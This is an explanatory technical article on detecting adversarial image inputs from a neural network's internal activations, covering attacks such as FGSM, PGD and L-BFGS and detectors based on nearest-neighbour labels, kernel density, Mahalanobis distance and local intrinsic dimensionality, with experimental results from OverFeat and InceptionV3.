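# Detecting adversarial inputs and estimating confidence from a neural network's internal activations

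## What an adversarial input does to a network, and why its own confidence misleads

An adversarial input is one that someone has deliberately altered, usually slightly, to make a machine-learning system give a wrong answer. The best-studied cases are photographs, where a change too faint for a person to notice can turn a correct label into an absurd one. Many researchers have tried to build networks that resist such changes, with partial success. Others have taken on the more modest task of detecting suspect inputs and declining to rely on the network's answers to them. To do this, a detector can compare the intermediate numbers the network computes on the way to its answer with those that the training examples produced.

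### Layers, activations and softmax

A neural network classifier is a chain of functions called layers. The first layer takes the input (for an image, the brightness values of its pixels) and computes a list of numbers. The next layer takes that list and computes another, and so on to the end of the chain. Papernot and McDaniel (2018), in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, write a network of l layers as

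f(x) = fₗ₋₁( … f₁( f₀(x) ) … )

Each layer has its own weights, which are numbers adjusted during training. A training program runs labelled examples through the network and computes a loss, which is large when the network gives the true class a low probability. It then computes the gradient, which describes how the loss would respond to a small change in each weight, and adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. Most attacks start by extending this calculation back to the input to find how the loss would respond to a small change in each pixel.

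Each layer of a network is made up of units, and each unit computes one number. These numbers are the layer's activations for a given input. They are also the coordinates of a point, the input's representation at that layer, in a space with as many dimensions as the layer has units. *Adversarial image detection in deep neural networks* (Carrara, Falchi and colleagues, 2018) uses OverFeat, an image classifier with two late layers of 4,096 units each, so each of these layers represents a photograph as a point in 4,096 dimensions. Early layers of an image network typically respond to shapes and colours, and later ones to combinations of these. Images with similar content tend to have similar representations, which makes the distances between points informative, and image search engines already use this.

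At the end of the chain stand the logits, one unbounded score z per class. The softmax function turns them into positive numbers that sum to one:

pⱼ = exp(zⱼ) / ( exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₙ) )

Suppose a network classifies pictures as cat, dog or fox, and gives one picture the logits 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials of these logits are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.00, and dividing each by their sum, 11.11, gives probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The label is "cat", and the largest probability, 0.67, is the softmax confidence. Engineers commonly read it as the chance that the label is right.

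### Small changes that flip the answer

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) introduced the term "adversarial examples" and reported finding one close to every image tried, on every network tested. In one test on a small network for handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 to 1, crafted changes averaging 0.058 per pixel reduced accuracy on the training images to zero. Random noise of 0.1, nearly twice as strong, caused no errors in the same network. So the size of the change matters much less than its direction.

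*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) offers a simple account of why tiny input changes can mislead a network. Suppose a unit computes a weighted sum of n inputs, with weights of average magnitude m. If every input moves by a tiny amount ε, upwards where its weight is positive and downwards where it is negative, the sum grows by ε × m × n. With ε = 0.01 and m = 0.1, it grows by 1 for a thousand inputs and by 100 for a hundred thousand. Random changes largely cancel because they raise the sum about as often as they lower it. Real networks are not linear, but Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy argue that common designs are close enough to linear for the same effect to make them vulnerable. They count the success of their attack, which needs very little computation, as evidence for this.

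The ε in this calculation is the perturbation budget, the most that the attacker may change the input. It is usually measured by the L∞ or max norm, the largest change to any single pixel. Some attacks instead use the L2 norm (the Euclidean length of the whole change) or L0 (the number of pixels that change). Budgets vary widely between papers. Goodfellow's best-known demonstration altered an image by about the smallest step that an 8-bit file can store, whereas Carrara, Becarelli and colleagues, in *Adversarial examples detection in features distance spaces*, allowed changes of 20 to 80 brightness levels out of 255. Smaller changes are usually harder to detect, so a detection rate means little unless the budget is known.

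Three of the standard attacks take a budget as given and try to do as much damage as possible within it. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from the same paper by Goodfellow and his co-authors, spends the whole budget in one step and moves every pixel by ε in whichever direction raises the loss L:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL)

The basic iterative method (BIM), introduced by Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, repeats this step many times at a smaller size and clips the result to stay within the budget. Projected gradient descent (PGD), as used by Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, does the same from a random starting point inside the budget, often with many restarts. Mądry's group ran it from 100,000 random starts on each of several images, found that the final losses clustered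 tightly, and conjectured that no other attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. The conjecture has held up well enough that *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) describes PGD as the standard benchmark for defences. FGSM alone is a weak test of a detector, because this single-step attack underestimates how vulnerable a network is in the worst case (*Geometry Is Not Robustness*, 2026).

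Other attacks look for the smallest change that makes the network give a wrong label. Szegedy's group used L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimiser, to search for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong label while keeping every pixel in its valid range. The Carlini-Wagner attack, from *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), replaces the strict requirement of a wrong label with a purpose-built penalty, and has L0, L2 and L∞ versions. *DeepFool* (2015) treats the classifier as if it were linear near the input, steps towards the nearest boundary between classes, and repeats until the label changes. In experiments by Carrara and Becarelli's group, L-BFGS took roughly a hundred times as much computation as the gradient-sign attacks.

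### High confidence in a wrong answer

A network tricked in this way often still produces a high softmax confidence. When Goodfellow's team attacked a digit classifier with FGSM, it mislabelled 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6%. Training a similar network on adversarial images as well reduced the error rate to 17.9%, but the average confidence on the remaining errors was still 81.4%.

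This can happen because softmax depends only on the differences between the logits. Subtracting 10 from each logit in the example above gives −8, −9 and −10, but the probabilities remain 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If all the logits are low because the picture resembles none of the classes, the division removes that information. The probabilities must also sum to one, so the three-class network will assign some animal a probability of at least a third even when the picture shows a bus.

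Widening the gaps between the logits, however, changes the confidence a lot. With logits of 4, 2 and 0, it rises from 0.67 to 0.87. An attack that keeps increasing the loss after the label has flipped widens the gap in favour of the wrong class. Nothing in the calculation compares the input with the training examples, which affect the result only through the weights they helped set. The confidence measures only how the classes score relative to one another.

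Papernot and McDaniel conclude that softmax is unreliable for inputs away from the training data. They also point out that a low softmax value is ambiguous. Two classes may tie because the input is unclear, or because the training data contained nothing like it and the network is extrapolating. The first case might call for a better photograph, for example, and the second perhaps for a different model, but softmax can't distinguish them.

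Adversarial inputs do not always receive high confidence. An attack such as DeepFool stops soon after crossing a decision boundary, where the top two classes still have nearly equal scores, so rejecting inputs with a low maximum softmax value should catch some of its adversarial examples. An attacker can evade this check by pushing the input further past the boundary. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* recommends testing defenses against deliberately high-confidence adversarial examples.

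### Scoring a prediction against the training data

A softmax score does not compare the input with the training data, so an obvious remedy is to add that comparison. Carrara, Falchi and colleagues proposed a general way to do this in 2019 in *ERCIM News*, the magazine of a European consortium of computing research institutes. Each prediction would get an "authenticity score", an estimate of how far the input's internal representations differ from what the training set would lead one to expect. They had built two versions, one that searches a single layer for the nearest training images and another that follows the input's position from layer to layer. They treated attack detection as one case of the broader problem of assigning confidence to a decision by explaining it in terms of the training data.

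The 2018 paper on OverFeat gives two reasons to trust a network's hidden layers more than its output. First, the usual attacks target the final classification, and their objectives contain no term for the hidden layers. Second, the altered image still looks like the original, and hidden layers are good at capturing visual similarity. Papernot and McDaniel add that the input begins in its correct class and ends in a wrong one, so some layer must have moved it from one to the other. Their argument is sound but limited, because it applies equally to a mistake on an unaltered photograph.

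The proposal in *ERCIM News* bundles together several claims, and evidence for one of them does little for the rest.

The most basic claim is that attacks leave a trace in the activations. Dong, Su and colleagues (2017) tested something close to this in *Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Adversarial Examples*. They took the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and made ten adversarial versions of each, aimed at the ten classes the networks considered least likely. Then they measured distances in the last convolutional layer (a late layer that still works on image regions) of three networks. The adversarial images lay further from genuine images of their original class than those genuine images lay from one another, by an average of 7% in AlexNet, 26% in VGG-16 and 34% in ResNet-18. They also lay 20 to 27% closer to the target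 class than images of the original class normally do.

The average image does move in the expected direction. But half a million images can establish an average shift of 7% beyond doubt even when the individual images are too mixed to tell apart. The very unlikely targets may also have made the shift larger than an attacker would need. An attack also doesn't have to leave a trace. Carrara and Becarelli's group recount that Sabour and colleagues showed in 2015 that an attacker can target a hidden layer directly and move an image's representation towards that of another image.

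The claim that the trace can serve as a filter is stronger, and testing it requires a few definitions. A detector gives each input a score and flags the input when the score passes a threshold. A flagged adversarial input is a true positive, and a flagged genuine input is a false positive. Some papers, including the 2018 paper on OverFeat, count genuine inputs as the positives, so a true positive rate of 90% in those papers means that the detector wrongly flags 10% of genuine inputs.

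A stricter threshold catches more attacks but also rejects more genuine inputs, so it's easy to improve one rate by worsening the other. Two summary figures account for this trade-off. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen adversarial input scores as more suspect than a randomly chosen genuine one. If two adversarial inputs score 0.9 and 0.6 and three genuine ones score 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the adversarial input scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.83. Random guessing gives 0.5. Equal-error accuracy is the accuracy at the threshold where the share of attacks the detector misses equals the share of genuine inputs it wrongly flags. If both shares are 15%, the accuracy is 85%, whatever the mix of attacks and genuine inputs in the test.

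Neither figure means much without a description of the attacker. An unaware, or "zero-knowledge", attacker targets the classifier without knowing that a detector exists. An informed, or "perfect-knowledge", attacker has access to both and can search for one change that fools the classifier while keeping the detector's score low. In between is an attacker who knows the type of defence but not its parameters or training data. Carrara and Becarelli's group call the unaware attacker an over-optimistic assumption, though a reasonable first benchmark, and note that many detectors fail against informed attackers. Both methods in the *ERCIM News* article had been tested only against unaware attackers, and the article left tests against informed ones to future work. The methods' detection rates therefore show how they performed against attacks of the time that were not designed to avoid detection.

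The most ambitious claim is that the same score measures confidence. To do so, it would have to be low wherever the network is likely to be wrong, whether or not anyone has tampered with the input. A detector that recognised every PGD image by some peculiarity of PGD could still be useless for this purpose. In the 2018 experiments, the score was clearly worse at picking out unaltered photographs that OverFeat misclassified than at picking out attacks.

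## Scoring one layer against the training images

The simpler of the two authenticity scores uses a single layer. The detector finds the training images whose activations in that layer are closest to the input's, then checks how many of them have the label the network predicted. If almost none do, it rejects the prediction. Carrara, Falchi and colleagues tested this on one layer of OverFeat in *Detecting adversarial example attacks to deep neural networks* (2017), and their 2018 paper added more layers and a second network.

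### From an image to a score

The network first classifies the image as usual. In the same pass, the detector copies the activations of one hidden layer, which adds almost no computation because the network computes them anyway.

The 2017 paper uses pool5, the last OverFeat layer that still works on image regions. Its activations form 1,024 grids of 6 by 6 numbers, and each grid records how strongly the image matches one learned visual pattern at 36 positions. Carrara and colleagues replace each grid with its average, a step called global average pooling. This reduces 36,864 numbers to 1,024 and discards position, so two photographs of the same dog can lie close together even if the dog is on the left in one and on the right in the other.

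The detector then shortens the list again with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. It keeps the leading 256 directions and whitens them, rescaling them so that the points spread equally along each one. Without whitening, a coordinate with a wide spread can outweigh the rest, because Euclidean distance adds up squared differences. Suppose one coordinate typically varies by 100 and another by 1, and two images differ by 50 in the first and by 3 in the second. The plain distance is √(50² + 3²) = 50.1, and nearly all of it comes from the first coordinate, where a difference of 50 is unremarkable. After whitening, the differences are 0.5 and 3, and the distance is 3.04, most of which comes from the unusual difference in the second coordinate.

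The shorter list also makes the search practical. At four bytes per number, the full pool5 activations of a million training images would take up about 147 gigabytes, while 256 numbers per image take up about 1 gigabyte.

The detector now looks up the k training images nearest to the input. *Robust Nearest Neighbour Retrieval Using Targeted Manifold Manipulation* (2025) gives the usual reason for searching among activations and not among the pixels themselves: in pixel space, even minor noise often changes which images count as neighbours. Each neighbour has a known label, and the score for the predicted class c is the weighted share of neighbours that carry it:

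s(x, c) = Σ wᵢ · 1[cᵢ = c] / Σ wᵢ, with both sums running over i = 1, …, k

Here cᵢ is the label of the i-th nearest neighbour, wᵢ is its weight, and the bracket equals 1 if the two labels agree and 0 if they don't. Carrara and his co-authors compared three weightings:

- equal weights, wᵢ = 1
- rank weights, wᵢ = 1/i
- distance weights, wᵢ = 1/dᵢ², where dᵢ is the distance from the input to the neighbour

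For example, suppose the network labels a picture "dog" and k = 5. The neighbours, in order, are cat, cat, dog, cat and cat, at distances 1, 1, 2, 2 and 2. With equal weights, the score is 1/5, or 0.20. The rank weights are 1, 0.5, 0.333, 0.25 and 0.2, which sum to 2.283, so the score is 0.333/2.283 = 0.146. The distance weights are 1, 1, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.25, which sum to 2.75, so the score is 0.25/2.75 = 0.091. Rank and distance weighting both lower the score because they give more weight to the two closest images, which are cats.

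With a larger k, the weighting can change what the score measures. Among 1,000 neighbours, the ten nearest account for 1% of the total weight under equal weighting and 39% under rank weighting.

The last step compares the score with a threshold and rejects the prediction if the score is lower. The detector never replaces the network's answer with the neighbours' highest-scoring class. Carrara and colleagues expected the neighbours to be a poor classifier, so that even a correct prediction would often not have the highest neighbour score. But they thought it implausible that a correct class would have a *very low* score. The detector therefore rejects a prediction only when practically nothing in the training data near the input supports the label.

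The method computes its score using only the original network and its training images, so it needs no second network or examples of attacks. Someone still has to choose the layer, the processing and the threshold.

### The OverFeat experiment

For the first test, Carrara and colleagues picked one correctly classified ImageNet validation photograph from each of the 1,000 classes. They attacked every photograph twice, once with FGSM and once with L-BFGS, each time targeting a randomly chosen wrong class. FGSM produced 1,000 adversarial images, and L-BFGS, which failed on eight photographs, produced 992. They also collected 999 unaltered photographs that OverFeat misclassifies, one for each class except yellow lady's slipper, an orchid that the network always classified correctly.

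They searched the whole ImageNet training set with k = 1,000, which is on the same order as the number of images in one class. If the 1,000 neighbours were drawn at random from 1,000 classes of similar size, about one would belong to the predicted class, so a rough baseline for the score is 0.001.

The table gives the equal-error accuracy in per cent over both attacks together, with distance weights.

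| Layer | No processing | Scaled to unit length | PCA and whitening |
|---|---|---|---|
| pool5 | 70.4 | 79.1 | 85.0 |
| fc6 | 82.0 | 76.3 | 75.3 |
| fc7 | 81.9 | 73.9 | 73.1 |

The best setting, pool5 with PCA and whitening, misses about 15% of the attacks and wrongly flags about 15% of the correctly classified photographs. The choice of weighting made hardly any difference at this setting (84.8 to 85.0%). PCA and whitening made a large difference, moving pool5 from the worst of the three layers to the best.

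By contrast, fc6 and fc7, the two layers of 4,096 units, do best without PCA. Carrara's group attributes this to dropout, a training technique that switches off random units so that the others can't come to depend on them. Units trained this way already carry fairly independent information, so PCA has less redundancy to remove. That would explain why PCA doesn't help in fc6, but it doesn't obviously explain a loss of nearly seven points. Some of the loss may simply come from reducing 4,096 numbers to 256.

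The detector's performance also differs between the attacks, which the combined figures don't show. With unprocessed fc6 activations and equal weights, it reaches 88.8% on FGSM but only 76.4% on L-BFGS. Carrara et al. attribute this to the size of the change, since L-BFGS looks for the smallest change that works. But a smaller change should be harder to detect at every layer, and at pool5 with PCA and whitening, L-BFGS is slightly easier to detect than FGSM (86.5% against 83.5%). A better explanation may be that L-BFGS optimises the image until its late-layer activations closely resemble those of the target class, while FGSM's single gradient step only disturbs them. The second experiment further supports this explanation.

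Anyone using the score as a filter would probably choose a threshold that gives fewer false alarms than the one where error rates are equal. At a threshold of about 0.002, about twice the random baseline, the detector flags more than half of the L-BFGS images and more than 40% of the FGSM images, but fewer than 2% of the correctly classified photographs. Raising the threshold catches about 80% of the attacks but also flags up to 10% of those photographs. Even a 2% false alarm rate may be far too high where attacks are rare.

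The strict threshold rejects only about 10% of the untouched photographs that OverFeat misclassifies. At equal error rates, the best pool5 setting with distance weights reaches 63.6% on these photographs, not far above guessing.

Carrara and colleagues suggest that the scores could still be useful when they overlap too much to classify single images. A service could average the scores of all images from one source and block the source if the average is suspiciously low. They did not test this, but averaging should help because it reduces the variation between individual images while preserving small shifts in the same direction.

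Neither paper reports how many of the attacked images a simple check on softmax confidence would have caught. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) found that such a check can work well for CLIP, a model that classifies a picture by comparing it with short text descriptions. The images were attacked with PGD and Carlini-Wagner, without any attempt to evade detection. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny photographs, low softmax confidence alone gave an AUC of 0.90 against PGD and 0.70 against Carlini-Wagner for one version of the model. The AUC against PGD was 0.67 on another dataset, STL-10, and 0.99 on a third, Tiny-ImageNet. These results can't establish how well the check would work on OverFeat, but they make it hard to say how much of the 85% is an improvement over the network's own output.

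### Which layer to read

The second experiment used InceptionV3, a more recent image classifier built from a long series of blocks with names such as mixed_6d. Carrara and colleagues took the 1,000 development images from a 2017 competition on adversarial attacks, excluded those the network misclassified, and attacked the rest with two methods. The first was a single FGSM step of 16 brightness levels. The second, a targeted form of the basic iterative method, took 20 steps of one level each towards a fixed, randomly chosen class and limited the total change to 16 levels.

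They also made a copy of each image with random noise of up to 16 levels and counted the copies as genuine if the network still classified them correctly. This is a sensible precaution because a detector that responded only to graininess would also flag the noisy copies and lose accuracy.

After every block they averaged the activation grids, reduced the result to 256 numbers with PCA and ran the same neighbour search. The table shows results from an early block to the last one, again in per cent and with distance weights. "Both" is their weighted mean over the two attacks, and "mistakes" covers wrong answers that no attack caused.

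| Layer | Both | FGSM | Iterated attack | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| maxpool_5a | 59.8 | 58.3 | 60.9 | 45.7 |
| mixed_5d | 66.6 | 63.8 | 68.8 | 57.8 |
| mixed_6a | 72.0 | 68.8 | 74.4 | 62.7 |
| mixed_6c | 77.6 | 71.4 | 82.3 | 69.2 |
| mixed_6d | 79.2 | 71.6 | 85.0 | 69.5 |
| mixed_6e | 74.4 | 72.8 | 75.5 | 72.6 |
| mixed_7a | 76.7 | 74.4 | 78.3 | 73.1 |
| mixed_7b | 72.7 | 74.4 | 71.4 | 76.1 |
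| mixed_7c | 62.2 | 74.5 | 52.8 | 79.0 |

Accuracy on the two attacks together rises from 59.8% to 79.2% at mixed_6d, then falls, with one interruption, to 62.2% at the end. Carrara's group attribute this pattern to two opposing effects. Early activations describe colours, edges and textures, which images of any class can share, so the neighbours' labels reveal little about an image's class. The labels are much more informative in the last layers, but by then the attack has moved the representation among training images of the wrong class, so the neighbours agree with the network's wrong answer. Somewhere in between, the representation already reflects what the picture shows, and the attack has not yet moved it among images of the wrong class.

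If steering causes the decline, the separate columns should show it only for attacks that steer. Accuracy does fall only on the iterated attack, which repeatedly corrects its course towards one class, dropping from 85.0% at mixed_6d to 52.8% at the last block, close to chance. FGSM takes a single step and cannot correct itself, and accuracy on it hardly changes after mixed_7a. Accuracy on ordinary mistakes rises through the last block. This single experiment fits the account well, and its results also match the contrast between L-BFGS and FGSM in OverFeat's late layers.

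No layer is best for everything. In InceptionV3, mixed_6d is better for detecting carefully optimised attacks. The network's own mistakes are easier to catch at mixed_7c, but the defence against the iterated attack breaks down there.

According to Carrara and his co-authors, the 79% for mistakes was well above what they had seen on OverFeat because the random noise had produced many wrong answers that were easy to recognise. The improvement in later layers is more believable than the figure itself, since it also appeared on OverFeat, where every mistake involved an untouched photograph. With rank weights and whitening, accuracy on OverFeat's mistakes rose from 65.0% at pool5 to 72.0% at fc6.

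Distance weighting matters more in InceptionV3 than in OverFeat, mainly in the early blocks. At maxpool_5a, equal weights give 51.1% on the two attacks combined, compared with 59.8% for distance weights. By mixed_6d, the gap shrinks to 1.4 points.

*Unity is strength* (2021) examines three detectors that measure something else, using a ResNet, another common image classifier. It finds that their most useful layer also depends mostly on the attack, and less on the dataset and the detector. That layer was the last one for DeepFool and mainly the second or fourth for the other attacks. The DeepFool result fits the steering account, since that attack stops just across the class boundary and is unlikely to push the late representation deep into the wrong class.

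*SpectralDefense* (2021) is harder to reconcile with the InceptionV3 results, where the neighbour score detected FGSM best in late layers. Its detector works best on FGSM in very early layers. It detects unusual frequencies in the activation grids, such as the fine, regular texture a perturbation leaves. Presumably this texture is clearest before later layers remove it, and detecting it doesn't require class information. If so, the best layer for one detector is a poor guide to the best layer for another.

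Practitioners nevertheless often default to the penultimate layer, the last one before the logits. *Robust Nearest Neighbour Retrieval* chooses it because earlier layers have more dimensions, so searching them takes a lot of computation, and because their activations may mix several properties and capture meaning less well. The first objection matters much less once pooling and PCA have cut the representation to 256 numbers. The second applies to the earliest InceptionV3 blocks but not to mixed_6d.

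Research on out-of-distribution inputs, those of a kind absent from the training data, has also turned to earlier layers. Uselis (2025), in *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization*, reports that intermediate layers are less sensitive to shifts in the data than the penultimate layer, and that classifiers built on them often generalize better to unfamiliar data. However, *Mysteries of the Deep* (2025) found no set of layers that detected unfamiliar inputs reliably in every case. The best combinations were similar only when the training dataset was the same.

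This leaves the problem of choosing a layer before the attack arrives. *Leveraging Intermediate Representations for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports results for a "Best Hidden Layer", but it uses the correct answers to pick that layer and presents the choice as hypothetical. The 79.2% for InceptionV3 has a milder form of the same weakness, because it is the highest of 36 results (twelve layers, three weightings) and Carrara's group chose it on the same images that they report. The blocks on either side of mixed_6d reach 77.6% and 74.4%, so choosing one of them instead would have lowered the result by 1.6 or 4.8 points on these attacks. The drop could be larger on a different kind of attack.

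### The attacks that get through

Carrara and colleagues also looked at individual attacked images with unusually high scores, and in most of them the true class and the false one look alike. A basenji (a small reddish dog with pointed ears) misclassified as an Arctic fox scored 0.13, more than a hundred times the random baseline. A wine bottle misclassified as a soda bottle scored 0.08. The 2018 paper adds a Greater Swiss Mountain dog misclassified as a Bernese mountain dog and a jeep misclassified as a pickup truck, both with scores of 0.11.

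The score cannot reliably detect attacks that change the label to a similar class. A photograph of a jeep lies near many pickup trucks in the training set whether or not anyone has altered it, and those neighbours support the false label "pickup truck". The attack only has to move the output across a nearby decision boundary.

The successes mostly involve classes that look very different. An assault rifle labelled as a Border terrier scored 0.00, as did a lizard labelled as a wooden fence, and a bikini labelled as a pomegranate scored 0.01. But resemblance between the classes does not explain every score. A Weimaraner (a grey hunting dog) labelled as a lorikeet (a brightly coloured parrot) still scored 0.10, while a knee pad labelled as a punching bag, arguably a closer match, scored 0.00. There are too few examples to tell how many of the misses come from lookalike classes.

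If resemblance is the main cause, the experiments probably overstate how well the detector works. Both picked the target class at random from a thousand, and a random class seldom looks like the original. Some real attackers will want a particular label, but someone trying to get a picture of a rifle past a content filter needs only a harmless one and can try the closest harmless class. Attacks such as DeepFool, which push an image towards the nearest decision boundary, should tend to end up in similar classes even when the attacker doesn't choose a target.

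However, these misses are often the least harmful mistakes. Confusing two breeds of mountain dog matters less than mistaking a rifle for a terrier. The harm depends on the labels, though, since two road signs can look much alike but require opposite actions from a driver.

### When the attacker knows about the neighbours

All of these results come from early work in which attackers were unaware of the detector, so their attacks had no term for mixed_6d or pool5. An informed attacker can add such a term, pulling the activations at the chosen layer towards those of training images of the target class while also pulling the output towards that class. Papernot and McDaniel tried an attack on the representation against their own method, Deep k-Nearest Neighbors, which uses an input's nearest neighbours at several layers.

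More recent tests of informed attacks use a simpler neighbour score that ignores labels. *GeoDetect* (Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) averages the distance from the input to its ten nearest neighbours in a small batch of clean examples, and flags the input if that average is large. The paper applies this score to vision-language models, which relate pictures to text, with changes of at most 8 brightness levels out of 255. The AUC was 0.99 or higher against unaware attacks on CLIP's image representation in an image-search task.

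Two of their other models, ALBEF and TCL, have a further stage that merges the image with the text. An attack on the merged representation barely needed to change the image representation, which the detector still read. The AUC fell to between 0.55 and 0.57 for ALBEF and to about 0.33 for TCL. A value below 0.5 means that the attacked images tended to lie closer to the clean examples than genuine images did.

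The label-based score measures conflict between the neighbours' labels and the predicted class, so it works better at a layer where the attack has not moved the representation, whereas the distance score works only where the attack has moved it somewhere unusual. A layer chosen for one score may therefore be a poor choice for the other.

Hasanebrahimi's group then let the attacker optimise against the distance score as well, though with a different batch of clean examples from the one used for detection, and the AUC dropped to between 0.50 and 0.74. They describe their approach as robust to such attacks, but the neighbour distance was weak at best and no better than chance at worst. Vashagh and Razavi-Far also ran attacks that took the detector into account and got similar results, with a mean AUC of 0.69 on CIFAR-10 and 0.74 on STL-10. Their own detector, which the comparison was meant to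 promote, did better at 0.79 and 0.84. All of these figures are upper limits, because a stronger attack may exist.

These results do not measure the 2018 method, which uses labels and a different kind of network. In one respect, that method is harder for an informed attacker to fool. An altered image can fool the distance score by being close to clean examples of any class, but to fool the label-based score it must be close to training images of the class the network now predicts. That may be difficult for a rifle disguised as a terrier, but it is hardly an obstacle for a jeep disguised as a pickup truck.

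## Other ways to measure distance from the training data

Counting neighbours discards most of the information about distance. The score is a ratio, so an input whose 1,000 nearest training images all have the predicted label scores 1, even if the nearest is far away. In 2017 and 2018, three groups proposed detectors that use the distances themselves. They tested these detectors on small image classifiers that are now well out of date, but researchers still use all three measures as baselines.

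### Kernel density and dropout

Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, measure how densely the training examples of the predicted class surround the input in the last hidden layer. If φ(x) stands for the activations of that layer, the kernel density is

K(x) = Σ exp( −‖φ(x) − φ(xᵢ)‖² / σ² ), summed over all training examples xᵢ of the predicted class

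Each training example adds a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks quickly with its distance from the input, and an input with a low total is suspicious. With σ = 1, examples at distances 0.5, 1 and 3 add 0.78, 0.37 and 0.0001.

The bandwidth σ sets how far each training example's influence extends. If it is too small, the density drops to almost nothing in the gaps between ordinary examples. If it is too large, the estimate doesn't clearly distinguish the class from its surroundings. The right value varies a lot between datasets. The detector also has to store every training example and compare each input with all the examples of one class.

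The method assumes that an attack moves an image out of its own class's region without moving it fully into the wrong class's. Feinman's group followed a few handwritten digits through the steps of a BIM attack, and the results roughly fit this assumption. The density for the true class fell, the density for the wrong class rose, and the two usually crossed near the step where the label changed.

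Some attacked images do end up very close to the wrong class, where density is little help. For these, Feinman and colleagues add a second measure based on dropout. They leave dropout switched on after training, run the image through the network T = 50 times with different random units disabled, and calculate how much the outputs vary:

U(x) = (1/T) Σ ŷᵢ·ŷᵢ − ȳ·ȳ

Here ŷᵢ is the list of class probabilities from run i, and ȳ is the average of these lists. If every run gives (0.9, 0.1), U is 0. If half the runs give (1, 0) and half give (0, 1), U is 0.5. A high value suggests that the prediction depends on a few units, as it might near a decision boundary. Fifty runs per image take a lot of computation. *Adversarial Examples* (2018), an overview of the field, also objects that the method only works for networks with dropout, which newer designs were already replacing with other techniques.

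The experiment used MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 and SVHN (photographed house numbers). The attacks were FGSM, BIM, the L0 version of Carlini-Wagner, and JSMA, which makes large changes to a few selected pixels. The genuine inputs included copies with random noise as large as the attacks' changes. Combining the two measures gave an overall AUC of 0.926 on MNIST, 0.855 on CIFAR-10 and 0.902 on SVHN.

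Two versions of BIM show why uncertainty and density work better together than either does alone. On CIFAR-10, when the attack stopped at the first wrong label, uncertainty rose in 83% of images and density fell in 76%. When the attack continued far past the decision boundary, density fell in 99% of images but uncertainty rose in only 4%. The network was more certain about nearly all of these attacked images than about the originals.

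### Distance to the class means

Kernel density treats differences of the same length alike, whatever their direction. The Mahalanobis distance measures each difference relative to the usual spread in its direction. Suppose the training examples of a class are centred on the origin, with a standard deviation of 2 along the first coordinate and 0.5 along the second. The point (3, 0) is 3 units from the centre, or 1.5 standard deviations. The point (0, 1.5) is only 1.5 units away, but that is 3 standard deviations, so it is more unusual.

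In general, for a point z and a class with mean μ, the distance is

d(z) = √( (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ) )

where Σ is now the covariance matrix, a table of how much each coordinate varies and how the coordinates vary together. In the example, its inverse has 1/4 and 4 on the diagonal, which gives d² = 9/4 = 2.25 for the first point and 2.25 × 4 = 9 for the second. This is ordinary distance after whitening, the rescaling that Carrara's group applied before searching for neighbours.

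Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, turned this distance into a detector. They compute the mean activations μ꜀ of each class and one covariance matrix for all classes, based on how far each training example lies from its own class mean. The score is the negative squared distance to the closest class:

M(x) = max over c of −(f(x) − μ꜀)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ꜀)

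The classes share a matrix partly for practical reasons. A layer with 512 units needs a 512 by 512 matrix, and CIFAR-100's 500 training images per class are too few to estimate a separate one for each class.

The score assumes that every class forms a Gaussian cloud (dense in the middle and thinning out evenly) and that all the clouds have the same shape. Lee and colleagues argue that features trained under softmax might form such clouds, because the probability of each class given the activations would then have exactly the form of a softmax layer. But other distributions can lead to the same formula, so this doesn't show that the features are Gaussian. They also checked the assumption by classifying test images by their closest class mean, and got about the same accuracy as the network itself. This is good evidence that the means and covariance put the borders between classes in the right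 places, but much weaker evidence about the thin outer parts of the clouds, where a detector has to tell odd images from ordinary ones.

The Mahalanobis score M(x) also uses the closest class, even if the network predicted a different one. If an attack changes the predicted label but leaves the representation at some layer in the middle of the true class, M(x) is high at that layer and the input looks normal there. The kernel density for the predicted class and the neighbour-label score would both be low at that layer. A user of the Mahalanobis detector could get the same information by checking whether the closest class matches the prediction.

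Before the final scoring, Lee and colleagues change the image slightly in the direction that raises M, which separated genuine inputs from unusual ones more clearly in their tests. They also compute a score at the end of every block of the network and combine the scores. With both refinements and a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, the AUC was 0.999 on FGSM, 0.996 on BIM, 0.916 on DeepFool and 0.958 on Carlini-Wagner.

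### Local intrinsic dimensionality

The third measure is based on how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance, not on how far away they are. If points are scattered evenly, doubling the radius of a circle on a flat sheet multiplies the number of points inside it by 4, and doubling the radius of a sphere in a solid block multiplies the number by 8. The dimension is the logarithm of the factor by which the number grows, divided by the logarithm of the factor by which the radius grows, so the sheet has dimension ln 4 / ln 2 = 2 and the block has dimension ln 8 / ln 2 = 3.

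Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) applies this idea around a single point. If F(r) is the share of the data within distance r, then

LID = lim r · F′(r) / F(r), as r goes to 0

When F(r) grows as rᵐ, this ratio is m. Ma, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, estimate it from the distances r₁ to r_k of the k nearest neighbours:

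LID(x) ≈ −( (1/k) Σ log(rᵢ / r_k) )⁻¹

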